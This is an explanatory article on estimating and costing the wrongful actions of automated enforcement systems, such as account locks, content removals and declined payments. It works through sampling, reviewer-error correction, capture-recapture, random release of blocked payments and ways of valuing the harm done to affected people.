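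When a system becomes more active, its error rate can fall by more than the number of errors it makes. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes AI systems that caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%. Suppose the reviewers made 900 correct removals and 100 wrong ones, an error rate of 10%. An AI that makes 1,800 correct removals with an error rate of 4% still makes 75 wrong ones. The error rate falls by 60%, but the number of wrong removals falls by only 25%.

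For the first half of 2026, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. Facebook's figure has barely changed since the third quarter of 2025, while Instagram's seems to have risen by up to five points. Averages like these can hide short spikes in errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025. At the previous quarter's rate, doubling the errors for one day would add about 570,000 wrongful removals but raise the quarterly total by only about 1%.

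If the security firm's software judges 10 million logins and other events a year, the firm could report its 225 wrongful actions as a reassuring one event in 44,000. They are also 4.5% of the software's actions, and they affected 1.4% of employees. All three figures count only the mistakes that staff noticed and reversed. Meta samples its removals whether or not anyone has complained, but the firm has never rechecked the 4,700 locks and isolations that its staff left in place.

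## Estimating how many wrongful actions there were

### Checking a random sample

To estimate how many of the year's 5,000 actions were wrongful, the security firm picks 400 of them at random, including some that staff have already reversed. Analysts then investigate each one from scratch, using the definition of an error that the firm wrote down beforehand, and find that 40 were wrongful. The estimate for the year is

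all actions × (wrongful actions in the sample ÷ size of the sample)

which comes to 5,000 × 40 ÷ 400 = 500, more than twice the 225 the firm knew about.

A different sample of 400 might have included 35 wrongful actions, or 46. If *p* is the share of the sample that was wrongful and *n* is the sample size, in about 95 samples out of 100 the true share will lie within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) of *p*. Here that is about 3 percentage points, so the firm can estimate the total at roughly 350 to 650. Halving the width of that range takes about four times as many cases. Even if the analysts had found no wrongful actions in the 400, there could still have been about 37 in the year.

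The main burden is analyst time. A thorough investigation took 75 minutes on average in Kohgadai's survey, so 400 cases would take 500 hours, or about three months of one analyst's work. The formula works only if every action had the same chance of selection, so checking only cases with good records, or only those that looked odd, would make the estimate unreliable.

The US Department of Labor has used this method for years on refused unemployment benefits. State agencies, not AI systems, make these decisions under fixed legal rules, but the problem is the same. According to *Supporting Statement B*, the department's description of its sampling, every state investigates at least 150 refusals a year for each of three reasons: too little past pay, the way the job ended, and failure to meet a continuing condition such as looking for work. Investigators reread the file and contact claimants and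 employers. O'Rourke (2025), in *Workers Denied*, a brief for a workers' advocacy group, reports that between 9% and 19% of refusals over the past ten years were improper.

Investigators can't always reach the claimant. In 2023 they completed about 97% of these cases, but in 43% to 57% of them, depending on the reason for refusal, they never interviewed the claimant. They relied on employers and records instead, so they may have missed facts that only the claimant knew. The firm will have the same trouble reaching employees who have since left.

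Checkers should also record what kind of error they found. The US Food and Nutrition Service reports a 44.5% error rate for state decisions to refuse, end or suspend food benefits in the 2023 fiscal year, but that figure includes faulty procedures and unclear or late notices, so it is not the share of households that wrongly lost their benefits.

### Sampling each type of action separately

A simple random sample of 400 will contain about 320 account locks and only 80 device isolations. If 18 of the 80 isolations are wrongful, the estimated rate is 22.5%, but the true rate could be from 13% to 32%. That range is too wide to help the team that has to fix the isolation software.

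Stratified sampling avoids this by drawing a separate sample from each group. Suppose the firm checks 200 locks and 200 isolations, and finds that 14 of the locks and 44 of the isolations were wrongful. Applying the 7% rate to all 4,000 locks gives 280, and applying the 22% rate to all 1,000 isolations gives 220, for an estimated total of 500. Pooling the samples first would give a rate of 58 out of 400 and an estimate of 725, which is too high because isolations make up half the sample but only a fifth of the actions. The range for the total is about as wide as before, but the margin of error on the isolation rate shrinks from 9 percentage points to 6.

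Dividing the cases into groups can also show where the errors are. O'Rourke reports that in 2023 about 11% of refusals for insufficient past pay were improper. Among those where the agency had recalculated the worker's pay without looking beyond the standard period, 56% were improper. This group made up 7% of all refusals for insufficient past pay but, by the department's figures, more than a third of the improper ones.

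Small samples give imprecise estimates. The Department of Labor's December 2025 model report for an invented state shows an improper refusal rate of 11.55%, plus or minus 5.95 percentage points, based on 128 completed cases. A state with that result couldn't tell whether it was wrongly refusing one worker in 18 or one in six.

### Correcting for reviewers who make mistakes

The analysts who check the sample will sometimes be wrong too. Suppose they recognize a share *s* of the wrongful actions they see, and mistakenly call a share *f* of the correct actions wrongful. If the true share of wrongful actions is *t*, the share they report, *m*, will be

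*m* = *s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way for AI models that grade other models' work.

If the firm's analysts recognize 80% of wrongful actions and mislabel 2% of correct ones as wrongful, a reported share of 10% implies a true share of (10 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), or 10.3%, because the two kinds of mistake almost cancel out. If they mislabeled no correct actions, the true share would be 12.5%, or 625 actions. If they mislabeled 5%, it would be 6.7%, or about 333 actions.

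To estimate *s* and *f*, the firm needs a calibration set of cases whose answers it already knows, perhaps because a panel of senior staff has studied them closely. Suppose the analysts recognize 40 of 50 wrongful actions in the set and mistake 2 of 100 correct ones for wrongful. With only 100 correct cases, the true value of *f* could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, and the estimated total would fall from about 610 to about 200 as *f* rises across that range. Adding far more correct actions to the set would help, since most of the actions the analysts review are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) includes a method for dividing the calibration cases between wrongful and correct actions to narrow the final range.

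AI can make the checking much cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that draws a random sample every day and has an AI model label it, for less than a tenth of the cost of human review. The system samples risky and widely seen items more heavily, then corrects for this when calculating the result. It measures how often people see content that breaks the rules, but a company could check removals the same way. The base-rate problem affects reviewers too. If one item in 1,000 breaks the rules and the AI wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the rest, about half of its flags are false. Dobi and colleagues apply the Rogan–Gladen correction when the reviewer's false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. By that rule, the firm should apply it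 if its analysts label 1% or more of correct actions as wrongful.

The formula is unreliable when the reviewer is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together. With *s* at 20% and *f* at 5%, a reported rate of 8% implies a true rate of 20%, while a reported rate of 10% implies 33%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that when an AI judge catches only about a fifth of defects and reports one case in ten as defective, the true rate could be 29% to 56%. In one of its tests, the judge reported no defects, which left nothing to correct.

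A mistake is harder to detect when everyone makes it. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper from Meta, notes that if the software, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a policy in the same way, the audit results will look good and fewer appeals will succeed. A calibration set labelled by people from the same department would have the same fault, so at least some of the labellers should come from elsewhere.

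### Counting complaints

Employees filed 150 formal complaints about the year's actions, and the firm upheld 90 of them. It learned of the other 135 known errors from help desk calls or from colleagues who spotted them.

Dividing 90 by all 5,000 actions gives 1.8%, which is right only if every action that nobody complained about was correct. Dividing 90 by the 150 complaints gives 60%, but that rate covers only people who complained, and they are more likely than others to have been wronged. The same objection applies to the European figure that platforms overturned about 30% of contested moderation decisions. Without other evidence, the firm could say only that at least 90 actions were wrongful, if all the uncontested ones were correct, and at most 4,940, if they were all wrong.

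People have many reasons not to complain. They may not notice the action, for example if the software isolates a laptop overnight and releases it before its owner arrives. Waiting out a ten-minute lock can be less trouble than filling in the form. Some people can't complain because the form requires the account they have lost or because their contract has ended. Others assume that the software had a good reason or don't want to draw the security team's attention. According to Zamir's *How to measure false positives in fraud systems that hide them*, a guide on the website of the fraud-prevention company Sardine, even when customers do complain, the complaint usually stays in a support ticket or an inbox and never becomes a label attached to a particular decision.

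Agarwal and colleagues argue that complaints are still useful as a minimum. The estimate from complaints is biased because the people who complain aren't typical, but the minimum holds whoever they are. If *e* is the share of upheld complaints that weren't really errors, such as courtesies, then

wrongful actions ≥ (1 − *e*) × upheld complaints

Suppose the firm had promised that no more than 1.5% of its actions, or 75, would be wrongful. With 90 complaints upheld, it has broken that promise unless at least one in six of them was upheld as a courtesy or by mistake. The firm can check this with little extra work, and it needn't wait for every complaint, because late ones can only raise the minimum number of wrongful actions.

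To match complaints to actions, the firm has to count each complaint by the date of the action it concerns. Otherwise a January complaint about a December lock would count against the wrong year's actions. The firm should also count each action only once and leave out accounts it restored in bulk for other reasons. A low count doesn't show that there were few wrongful actions, and the check protects groups less if they complain less.

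### Combining two lists

The sample and the complaints can be more useful together. Suppose that 7 of the 40 wrongful actions in the sample had also led to an upheld complaint. Complaints therefore picked up 17.5% of the errors in the sample. If they picked up the same share of all errors, the 90 upheld complaints are 17.5% of the total, which is

90 × 40 ÷ 7 ≈ 514

The estimated total number of errors is the number on one list, times the number on the other, divided by the number on both. This method is called capture-recapture because ecologists developed it to count wild animals. They mark and release one catch, then count how many animals in the next catch have marks.

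The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list doesn't change an error's chance of being on the other. Two lists of errors that people happened to notice usually aren't independent. The employee and the manager are both likely to report a long, disruptive lockout, and neither is likely to report a minor one. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too small. Suppose the firm instead compares its 90 upheld complaints with 60 errors that managers reported, and 30 errors are on both lists. The estimate is 90 × 60 ÷ 30 = 180, far below the 500 estimated from the sample.

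A random sample solves much of this problem because it selects cases without regard to whether anyone complained. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, use this design to count recurrences of breast cancer in Atlanta, combining reports to a cancer registry with a random sample of 200 patients whose medical records staff reviewed. They also use the data more efficiently. Instead of multiplying the two lists, one can take the known errors as certain and scale up only the errors that the sample alone found:

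known errors + (errors found only in the sample ÷ share of actions sampled)

The firm sampled 8% of its actions, so the estimate is 90 + 33 ÷ 0.08, or about 503 wrongful actions, with a margin of about 135 either way. The simple capture-recapture estimate has a margin of about 260, because it depends so heavily on the 7 errors in common.

The firm can improve the estimate further by using all 225 errors it knew about. If 18 of them were in the sample, the other 22 sampled errors were new, and the estimate is 225 + 22 ÷ 0.08 = 500. This narrows the range from about 350–650 to about 390–610 with no extra work for the analysts.

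Agarwal and colleagues reject capture-recapture for content moderation, calling the estimate unstable "to the point of uselessness". They argue that an obviously wrong removal is more likely both to be appealed and to look wrong to an auditor. Auditing a random sample doesn't remove this problem, because auditors still list only the errors they recognize. If the firm's analysts missed a quarter of the wrongful actions in the sample by chance, the overlap with complaints would shrink in proportion and capture-recapture would still give about 500. If they mostly missed subtle errors that the employees hadn't noticed either, the estimate would be too low. *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (2022) adapts the method to error-prone diagnoses, but the firm would still need to know how often its analysts are wrong.

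Comparing the two lists is also a way to check the records. If the firm had upheld 700 complaints about the year's actions, but the estimate from the sample was at most 650 wrongful actions, one of the figures would almost certainly be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues think the most likely cause is that the complaints and the sample cover different sets of actions. They show that this comparison tests the measurements and is of little use for judging how well the software works.

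### Letting some blocked cases through

Reinvestigation works less well for declined payments, because a payment that never went through can't lead to a dispute or a delivery. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* and illustrated it with bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would have missed the hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Because the decisions being examined affect which outcomes are recorded, the people with recorded outcomes aren't a random sample of everyone.

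Records show the outcomes of approvals but not of refusals. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a small-loans company that wanted to compare software with its loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the software would have refused, the repayment records showed who was right. When the officer had refused a loan that the software would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. Similarly, a payments company can use its records to work out what a stricter threshold would do, but not a looser one. If it declined 10,000 payments last month, its records are consistent with any number of them being legitimate, from zero to 10,000.

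Approved payments that look similar can suggest how many blocked payments were legitimate, but exact estimates need two conditions, according to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026). The decision can't have depended on unrecorded information that also bears on the outcome, and every kind of case must have had some chance of approval. A fixed threshold breaks the second condition because payments above it have no chance of approval.

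A company can estimate how many of the payments it blocked were legitimate by releasing a random sample of them. Suppose it releases 1% of 10,000 blocked payments, or 100, and 62 prove legitimate. Then about 6,200 of the 10,000 were legitimate, with a 95% range of roughly 5,250 to 7,150. The other 38 released payments were fraudulent and, at $200 each, cost $7,600. Halving the width of the range would take 400 releases and cost about $30,000 in fraud.

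*Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, a manager at Stripe, describes the company's version of this method. In its simplest form, the system lets through 5% of the payments that score above the threshold. Manapat gives an invented example of a million payments, 100,000 of which score above it. The system releases 5,000 of these, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment stands for 20, so the system would otherwise have blocked about 80,000 fraudulent payments and 20,000 legitimate ones. Another 10,000 frauds scored below the threshold, so the same experiment also shows that the system catches 89% of all fraud.

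Releasing payments at the same rate regardless of score wastes money, because those with very high scores are nearly all fraudulent. Manapat's improved version releases many payments just above the threshold and very few with the highest scores, and it weights each released payment by 1 divided by its chance of release. Suppose the 10,000 declines are 6,000 borderline payments, released at a rate of one in 50, and 4,000 high-scoring ones, released at a rate of one in 200.

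| | Declined | Released | Legitimate | Weight | Estimated legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline score | 6,000 | 120 | 96 | 50 | 4,800 |
| High score | 4,000 | 20 | 7 | 200 | 1,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 140 | 103 | | 6,200 |

Without the weights, 103 legitimate payments out of 140 would suggest that about 7,400 of the declines were wrongful. The drawback of the weights is that one more legitimate payment in the high-scoring group would add 200 to the estimate. When Stripe tracked its results over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a huge weight entered or left the period.

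Another problem is that a thief may try the same card ten times in a row, and those attempts aren't independent pieces of evidence. Manapat handles this by making one random choice for the whole checkout session, either releasing all of its attempts or blocking them all.

The estimate also depends on fraud reports, which can take weeks to arrive. If the company looked at its 100 released payments after a fortnight, when cardholders had reported only 20 of the 38 frauds, it would conclude that 8,000 of the payments it declined were legitimate. Stripe allowed 60 days, and Zamir recommends at least 30 and preferably 90. Some fraud is never reported. If cardholders miss one fraud in ten, the 38 reported cases represent about 42, and the estimate of wrongful declines falls from 6,200 to about 5,800. Customers who dispute purchases they really made cause the estimate to be too low. If the customer's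 bank declines a released payment, the company can't tell whether it was fraudulent.

Stripe's *How we built it* reports that its fraud system, Radar, wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, and that fraud is of the order of one payment in 1,000. If both figures are right, Radar blocks about as many legitimate payments as there are fraudulent ones, so at most about half of its blocks are correct. The article doesn't explain how Stripe measured the 0.1%, so readers can't tell whether it came from random release.

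Random release is too dangerous when a single mistake could do serious or irreversible harm. A security team shouldn't leave a random 5% of suspected intruders in the network, and a platform shouldn't republish a random share of suspected death threats. With payments, the operator can exclude large amounts, but the estimate then covers only the smaller ones. The operator should also bear any losses, because the shop and the cardholder didn't agree to the experiment.

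### Trial runs, planted cases and indirect signs

A company can measure a new system before it does any harm by running a trial in which the software only records what it would have done, while staff work as usual. Suppose a new detector would have isolated 60 computers in a two-week trial, and analysts investigate all 60 and find that 9 were harmless. The firm can then expect about 9 wrongful isolations every two weeks if it switches the detector on. The main drawbacks are the time analysts spend and the risk of delay if one of the other 51 computers is under attack and nobody responds by hand.

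A quicker version uses past data. Before a retailer adds or changes a fraud rule, Stripe searches earlier payments for matches and reports how many led to disputes or fraud warnings. But payments that the old rules declined have no outcome, so the selective labels problem arises again. Zamir adds that testing a single rule ignores the other rules and reviewers that will act alongside it, and won't reveal software bugs. Stripe also advises trying a new threshold on a sample of payments before applying it to all of them, which reveals some of these problems but causes a few real errors.

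Planted cases are harmless activity that the firm stages to see whether the software acts against it. They measure the false positive rate, which the firm must multiply by the number of innocent cases to get a total. This is impractical for the system as a whole. The software judges 10 million events a year and makes about 500 wrongful actions, or one in 20,000, so the firm would need to plant 200,000 ordinary events to see about ten mistakes. Planted cases work much better for situations the firm already suspects of causing false positives. If 200 staged logins from hotel networks trigger 30 locks, the rate is 15%, and if real employees log in from hotels 1,000 times a year, that is about 150 wrongful locks. The estimate is accurate only if the staged cases resemble real ones, and the planted cases become useless if a developer tunes the software to pass the test.

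Indirect signs are easy to collect and useful for spotting changes. If the share of account locks followed by a call to the help desk within an hour rises from 8% to 20% after an update, someone should review the update that day. The percentage isn't an error rate, because guilty people also call, including some intruders trying to regain access to stolen accounts.

A customer's repeated attempts to pay can be stronger evidence. Zamir recommends linking declined payments to what the same customer did before and afterwards. If the same person pays with another card an hour later and no dispute follows, the first decline was probably wrong. This method requires software that can recognize a person across different cards and devices. It misses people who gave up, so the resulting count is roughly a minimum. An operator can also ask known customers whether a blocked payment was theirs, but a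 "yes" shouldn't lift the block, because thieves could then approve their own fraud.

### Choosing a method

| System | Main method | Useful additions |
|---|---|---|
| Locked accounts and isolated computers | Random sample, investigated from scratch | All known errors; trial runs for new detectors |
| Removed posts | Random sample, relabelled, as Meta does | Upheld appeals as a minimum |
| Declined payments, large company | Random release, weighted by the chance of release | Linking declines to later purchases |
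| Declined payments, small shop | Review of all or some declines | Asking known customers |
| Refused or stopped benefits | Random sample, with new interviews | Upheld appeals as a minimum |
| Any system not yet switched on | Trial run without action | Planted cases for known weak spots |

The choice of method depends mostly on whether the evidence is still available after the action. If it is, an organization can investigate a random sample without putting anyone at risk. If it isn't, the organization has to let a few cases through or accept a rougher estimate. Random release also needs many cases, because a shop that declines 40 payments a month and releases 1% of them would release fewer than one a month.

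For a small shop, a rough answer is usually good enough. Zamir says it hardly matters whether a rule is right 45% or 48% of the time. With only 40 declines a month, the owner can look at every one and phone the customers.

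## Putting a cost on wrongful actions

After estimating the number of wrongful actions, an organization has to find out what happened to the people affected by each one, or at least by each one in its sample.

### What to record

| Category | What to record | Who usually bears it |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Everyone who lost something, including people who depend on the target | The target, colleagues and customers |
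| Lost access | Hours until everything worked again | The same people, or the employer paying them to wait |
| Money | Lost sales, late fees, emergency replacements | The target, or the shop if a bank declined the payment |
| Staff time | Hours spent investigating the error and undoing it | The organization that made the error, and the target's own staff |
| Appeals | Hours spent on forms, proof of identity and chasing replies | The target |
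| Lasting effects | Customers who leave, people who post less | The organization, and anyone who would have read the posts |
| Permanent losses | Deleted files, missed deadlines | The target |

Lost access often lasts longer than the account lock that caused it. Google Cloud restored Railway's account about 20 minutes after the first failures, but Khanduri and De Arkland put the outage at about eight hours, because Railway had to recover its disks, machines and network separately. The volume of retried requests then led GitHub, a code-hosting service, to limit Railway's connections, which blocked some logins and software builds. Measuring only how long the account was locked would leave out nearly all of this disruption.

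It can also be hard to count the people an error affected. Railway has over three million users, according to TechRadar. Multiplying that number by eight hours gives 24 million user-hours, but many of those users probably weren't using Railway that night, and the figure leaves out everyone who tried to visit the sites and apps they run.

Software can collect some of these records by itself. Wikipedia's Automoderator tool automatically undoes suspicious edits. A plan for its dashboard, posted on Wikimedia Phabricator, where Wikipedia's developers track their work, includes the average time until someone reverses one of the tool's decisions and whether that person made the removed edit. The time spent on appeals is harder to get. An organization can see how long its own staff took, but it has to ask the people who appealed, including those who lost or gave up, how long they spent.

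Lasting effects rarely have a single cause. InfoQ quotes the Railway customer who made an emergency move to Azure as complaining of "too many mishaps and shortcomings". Blaming the loss of that customer entirely on one wrongful suspension would be too harsh on Google, but the suspension evidently made the move urgent.

### Counting each loss once

If software locks out a salaried employee for two hours, the employer pays for two hours and gets no work. Adding the employee's "lost wages" to that loss would count the same hours twice. A freelancer who charges by the hour loses the money instead, so who bears the loss depends on how the person is paid.

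Lost sales are also easy to overcount. A shop that loses a $200 order still has the goods, so if it would have made a $40 profit on the order, it has lost $40. If the customer never returns and the shop estimates its lost future profit from that customer at $300, that figure may already include the $40.

*FraudFox* (2026) describes a system for choosing which orders to investigate, and includes a "friction" cost for each honest customer investigated. This cost can be the customer's lost future spending or the price of a coupon meant to prevent that loss. Adding both in full would usually overstate the harm.

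Gains elsewhere can also partly offset one party's loss. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) defines the cost of refusing a good borrower as the lost profit, adjusted for what the lender can expect to earn by lending to somebody else. This adjustment is right for the lender's accounts, but the refused borrower gets nothing from the other loan. When a shop wrongly turns away a customer who then buys the same thing from a rival, the first shop's loss is the rival's gain, and the remaining harm is mostly the customer's time and annoyance.

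The simplest way to avoid counting a loss twice is to give each party a column and record each loss under whoever finally bears it. A total for society as a whole must then exclude amounts that merely moved from one party to another.

### The invented firm's bill

Suppose that in the following year the firm with 10,000 employees again has 5,000 automatic actions, 500 of them wrongful. In 495 of these, the software locks out one person for two hours. In the other five, it cuts off a shared server, and 200 people lose access for three hours. The help desk spends half an hour on each error, and the firm prices every hour at $60 to cover pay and overheads.

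| | Errors | Hours of lost access | Help-desk hours | Total cost | Cost per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person locked out | 495 | 990 | 247.5 | $74,250 | $150 |
| Shared server cut off | 5 | 3,000 | 2.5 | $180,150 | $36,030 |
| Total | 500 | 3,990 | 250 | $254,400 | $509 |

The five server errors are 1% of the errors but cause about 75% of the lost access. That share would be the same at any hourly price, as long as the firm used one price for everyone. Each server error surely takes more than half an hour of help-desk time, but even ten hours each would add less than $3,000.

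No error cost close to $509. If the firm used that average to judge an improvement that prevents 250 of the account locks, it would expect to save about $127,000. It would actually save $37,500, which is only slightly more than it would save by preventing a single server error.

A random sample is a poor way to find these five errors. If the firm checks 400 of the 5,000 actions, there is about a 66% chance that the sample will include none of them, which would put the estimated cost at around $75,000. If the sample included one, it would count as 12.5 cases, and the estimate would rise to about $525,000. A sample like this is unlikely to give an estimate near the true $254,400.

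The firm should therefore look for the largest cases first. It can list every action against a server, a shared computer or an administrator's account, have analysts check all of them, and sample only the rest. Outage records and sudden jumps in help-desk calls will turn up others. It is also more honest to describe each of these errors than to report only a yearly average, since five one year could easily be one or ten the next.

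### What an account is worth to its owner

An hourly wage is a reasonable price for an employee's time at work, but a poor measure of the harm to somebody who loses a personal account, which may be free and hold things that nobody sells. Economists can price free services by asking people how much money they would accept to do without them.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, asked American Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month for a payment. Each person saw one amount, between $1 and $1,000. To encourage truthful answers, the researchers carried out the choice of one respondent in every 200, paying those who had chosen the money after verifying that they had stayed off Facebook for the month. The median, the amount at which half the users would take the money, was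 about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, with overlapping ranges of uncertainty.

They also asked about whole categories of service, but without real payments. In 2017 the median person wanted $8,414 to go without all email for a year, $17,530 for all search engines and $322 for all social media. On this evidence, a firm that valued a lost email account the same as a lost social media account would underestimate the loss by a factor of about 26.

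Dividing $8,414, the amount people wanted for giving up all email for a year, by 365 gives an unreliable estimate of $23 for each day that somebody is wrongly locked out of email. This could be too high, because a person who loses one account can open another. It could also be too low, because people who give up email for money can warn their friends and save their files beforehand, which somebody locked out without notice can't do. The value also doesn't rise evenly with time. People wanted 2.7 times as much to give up Facebook for two weeks as for one.

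The median also ignores how much the worst-affected people lose. Someone who runs a business from an account might want a hundred times the median, and a total for all users has to include that loss. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors warn that a few extreme answers can unduly influence the overall results. The median avoids this, but multiplying it by the number of users doesn't give their total loss. As with the firm's server, the remedy is to separately survey the people who depend most on their accounts.

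Later work has repeated the method using choices with real consequences for participants. *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Facebook and smartphone cameras as part of a proposal to count free goods in economic statistics.

The more serious doubt is about what the answers mean. *Social media, wasting time, and product traps* (Sunstein, 2026) reports a survey in which the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use it but would demand $99 to stop. If a platform wrongly suspended 10,000 of these users for a month, the harm would be about $50,000 based on what they would pay and $990,000 based on what they would demand. Both totals also treat the median as the average, which may be wrong.

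For a wrongful suspension, the higher figure seems the better starting point, because the person already had the account and never agreed to give it up. Sunstein distrusts both figures, because people may name a tiny price to protest paying for something that has always been free, or a huge one without thinking about what else the money could buy. He describes an experiment in which Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid users to leave Facebook for four weeks. The users became happier and less anxious, yet the median person still wanted about $86 to stay away for another month.

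People may want money to leave social media partly because everyone else is still there. In a study of American college students by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, participants wanted $59 on average to leave TikTok for a month but would have paid $28 for everyone at their college, themselves included, to leave. A wrongful ban removes one person while their friends stay, so the $59 is closer to the harm it does. The doubt about whether people are better off with their accounts also applies to social media in particular, since few people would be happier without their email.

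### What people do afterwards

Another approach is to observe what people do after an error instead of asking them to put a value on it. Comparing the same person's behaviour before and after the error is often misleading. Suppose someone posts thirty comments during an argument, a filter deletes one, and they post only five the next week. The deletion may have put them off, or the argument may have ended.

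*Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) uses delays in moderation to estimate the effect of removing a comment. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, a person may keep posting for some time before a moderator removes an offending comment. The study compares people after a removal with people who had also posted an offending comment but whose removal came slightly later. Without this comparison, the results would have shown a spurious increase in the number of words people write after a removal.

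The effect of a deletion can also be estimated by comparing comments on either side of a threshold. Facebook's software scores comments for violence and incitement and deletes those above a certain score. Comments just above and just below it are almost alike, so any jump in the commenters' later behaviour is probably due to the deletion. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this method to 412 million comments by American adults from the summer of 2022. User reports and other systems also affect which comments Facebook deletes, so crossing the threshold only makes deletion more likely. The paper therefore divided the jump in later commenting by the jump in the chance of deletion. If people just above the threshold made one fewer comment on average, and their chance of deletion was 25 percentage points higher,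 each deletion would have prevented four later comments on average.

Among people with no recent violations, a deletion reduced comments over the following week by about 4.6, from the 13 made by people just below the threshold. Over four weeks, the estimated loss was 2 comments, with a range from a loss of 10 to a gain of 6. The effect seems to fade, though a lasting one is possible. Deletion also reduced later rule-breaking, and that effect persisted.

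The study doesn't show how many of these deletions were mistakes. Many deletions of borderline comments probably were, and a platform could have people relabel those comments and repeat the comparison for the ones that broke no rule. The estimated effect may also be too small, because Facebook hides comments that score just under the deletion threshold, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared deletion with hiding.

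Newcomers may be much easier to drive away. In a study of Wikipedia in *American Behavioral Scientist*, Halfaker et al. had people read the first edits of a sample of new editors, without knowing the dates, and pick out the editors who were at least acting in good faith. Limiting the sample to these editors brings the study closer to measuring false positives, although a well-meaning editor can still make an edit that deserves rejection. Of 1,708 such newcomers, those who had an edit undone in their first session had about 40% lower odds of editing again between two and six months later. The comparison adjusts for the year they joined and how much they had edited, but not for everything that affects whether a person stays.

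Rejection through an automated tool seemed to lower the odds further, but the estimate is so imprecise that the extra drop could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. More recent evidence points the other way. Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, examined 11.8 million removals on Reddit between 2021 and 2025. People were least likely to cut their posting sharply after a removal by a bot, and most likely to after one by an account representing the whole team of moderators. But the study compares kinds of moderator with each other, without a comparison group of people who had no post removed, and bots may handle more of the trivial breaches. There isn't yet good reason to put a higher cost on a machine's mistake than on a person's.

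Evidence about declined payments is weaker because much of it is self-reported. Javelin, a consultancy, reports that 39% of cardholders whose payment a bank wrongly declined say they abandoned the card. Some may have put it away for only a month, and others would have stopped using it anyway.

A bank could use its own records to estimate how many customers it loses through wrongful declines. Suppose it identifies 1,000 customers whose payments it wrongly declined, and matches each with a customer of similar age, spending and length of membership who had no decline. Six months later, 80 of the declined customers and 50 of the others have stopped using their cards. The bank therefore lost about 30 customers because of the declines, compared with the 390 it would have estimated from the survey's figure. With groups of this size, the real number could be from about 8 to 52.

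If the bank identifies the 1,000 by looking for declines followed by a successful purchase, it will find only customers who came back, and the harm will look close to zero. It can avoid this by calling a random sample of declined customers. A company that already uses random release can do better by comparing how much released and blocked customers with the same scores buy later. It would have to allow for the thieves in both groups and would need thousands of releases to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

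### When money is the wrong measure

A company that measures the cost of its mistakes by the customers it loses will care most about customers who can easily leave. Aite Group's *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017), based on a survey of 1,095 Americans, found that people with higher incomes are more inclined to leave their bank after a false decline. By this measure, wrongly declining a poor customer's payment is cheaper, even if the payment was for food. The measure also misses the harm to people whose benefits a government stops by mistake, because they can't switch to another provider. Valuing people's lost time at their hourly wage has the same bias, because it makes an hour of a cleaner's time worth less than an hour of a lawyer's.

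Harm grades avoid this by sorting errors according to what happened to people. The firm could use three:

| Grade | Meaning | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Inconvenience that ended with the lock | 470 |
| Serious | Lost work or money that the firm could make good | 28 |
| Lasting | A loss that nobody could restore, or harm to health, housing or income | 2 |

The 28 serious errors include those involving the five servers. One of the two that did lasting harm was an ordinary two-hour lock, during which an employee missed the deadline to enrol in the company's health insurance and had to wait a year. The firm priced this error at $150, the same as 494 others. No hourly price would have distinguished it from them, and a sample of 400 actions probably wouldn't have included it, so the firm should ask everyone affected by a reversed action whether they lost anything they couldn't get back.

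Grades need written definitions, preferably with examples, because two people can easily disagree about what is serious. The firm should have two people grade each case separately and check how often they agree. It shouldn't give the grades points or add them up. If a lasting harm scored ten points and a minor one scored one, ten people who waited two hours would count the same as one person who lost a year's insurance, which is the kind of comparison the grades were meant to avoid.

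### Whether a rough price is better than none

Some people would leave prices out altogether. The figure of $254,400 looks precise, but it depends on a guess about what an hour is worth and on the assumption that everyone without access stops working. People who repeat the figure tend to forget both. An organization can also choose assumptions that produce a small total, and outsiders may find this harder to spot than a false count. A statement such as "We made 500 mistakes, and five of them each stopped 200 people from working for three hours" is easy to understand and hard to manipulate.

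Anyone who decides how strict to make security software is weighing the harm of wrongful actions against the harm of breaches, even if only by instinct. Managers see a dollar figure for the breaches the software prevents, so if wrongful actions have no dollar figure, the harm they do is usually treated as zero.

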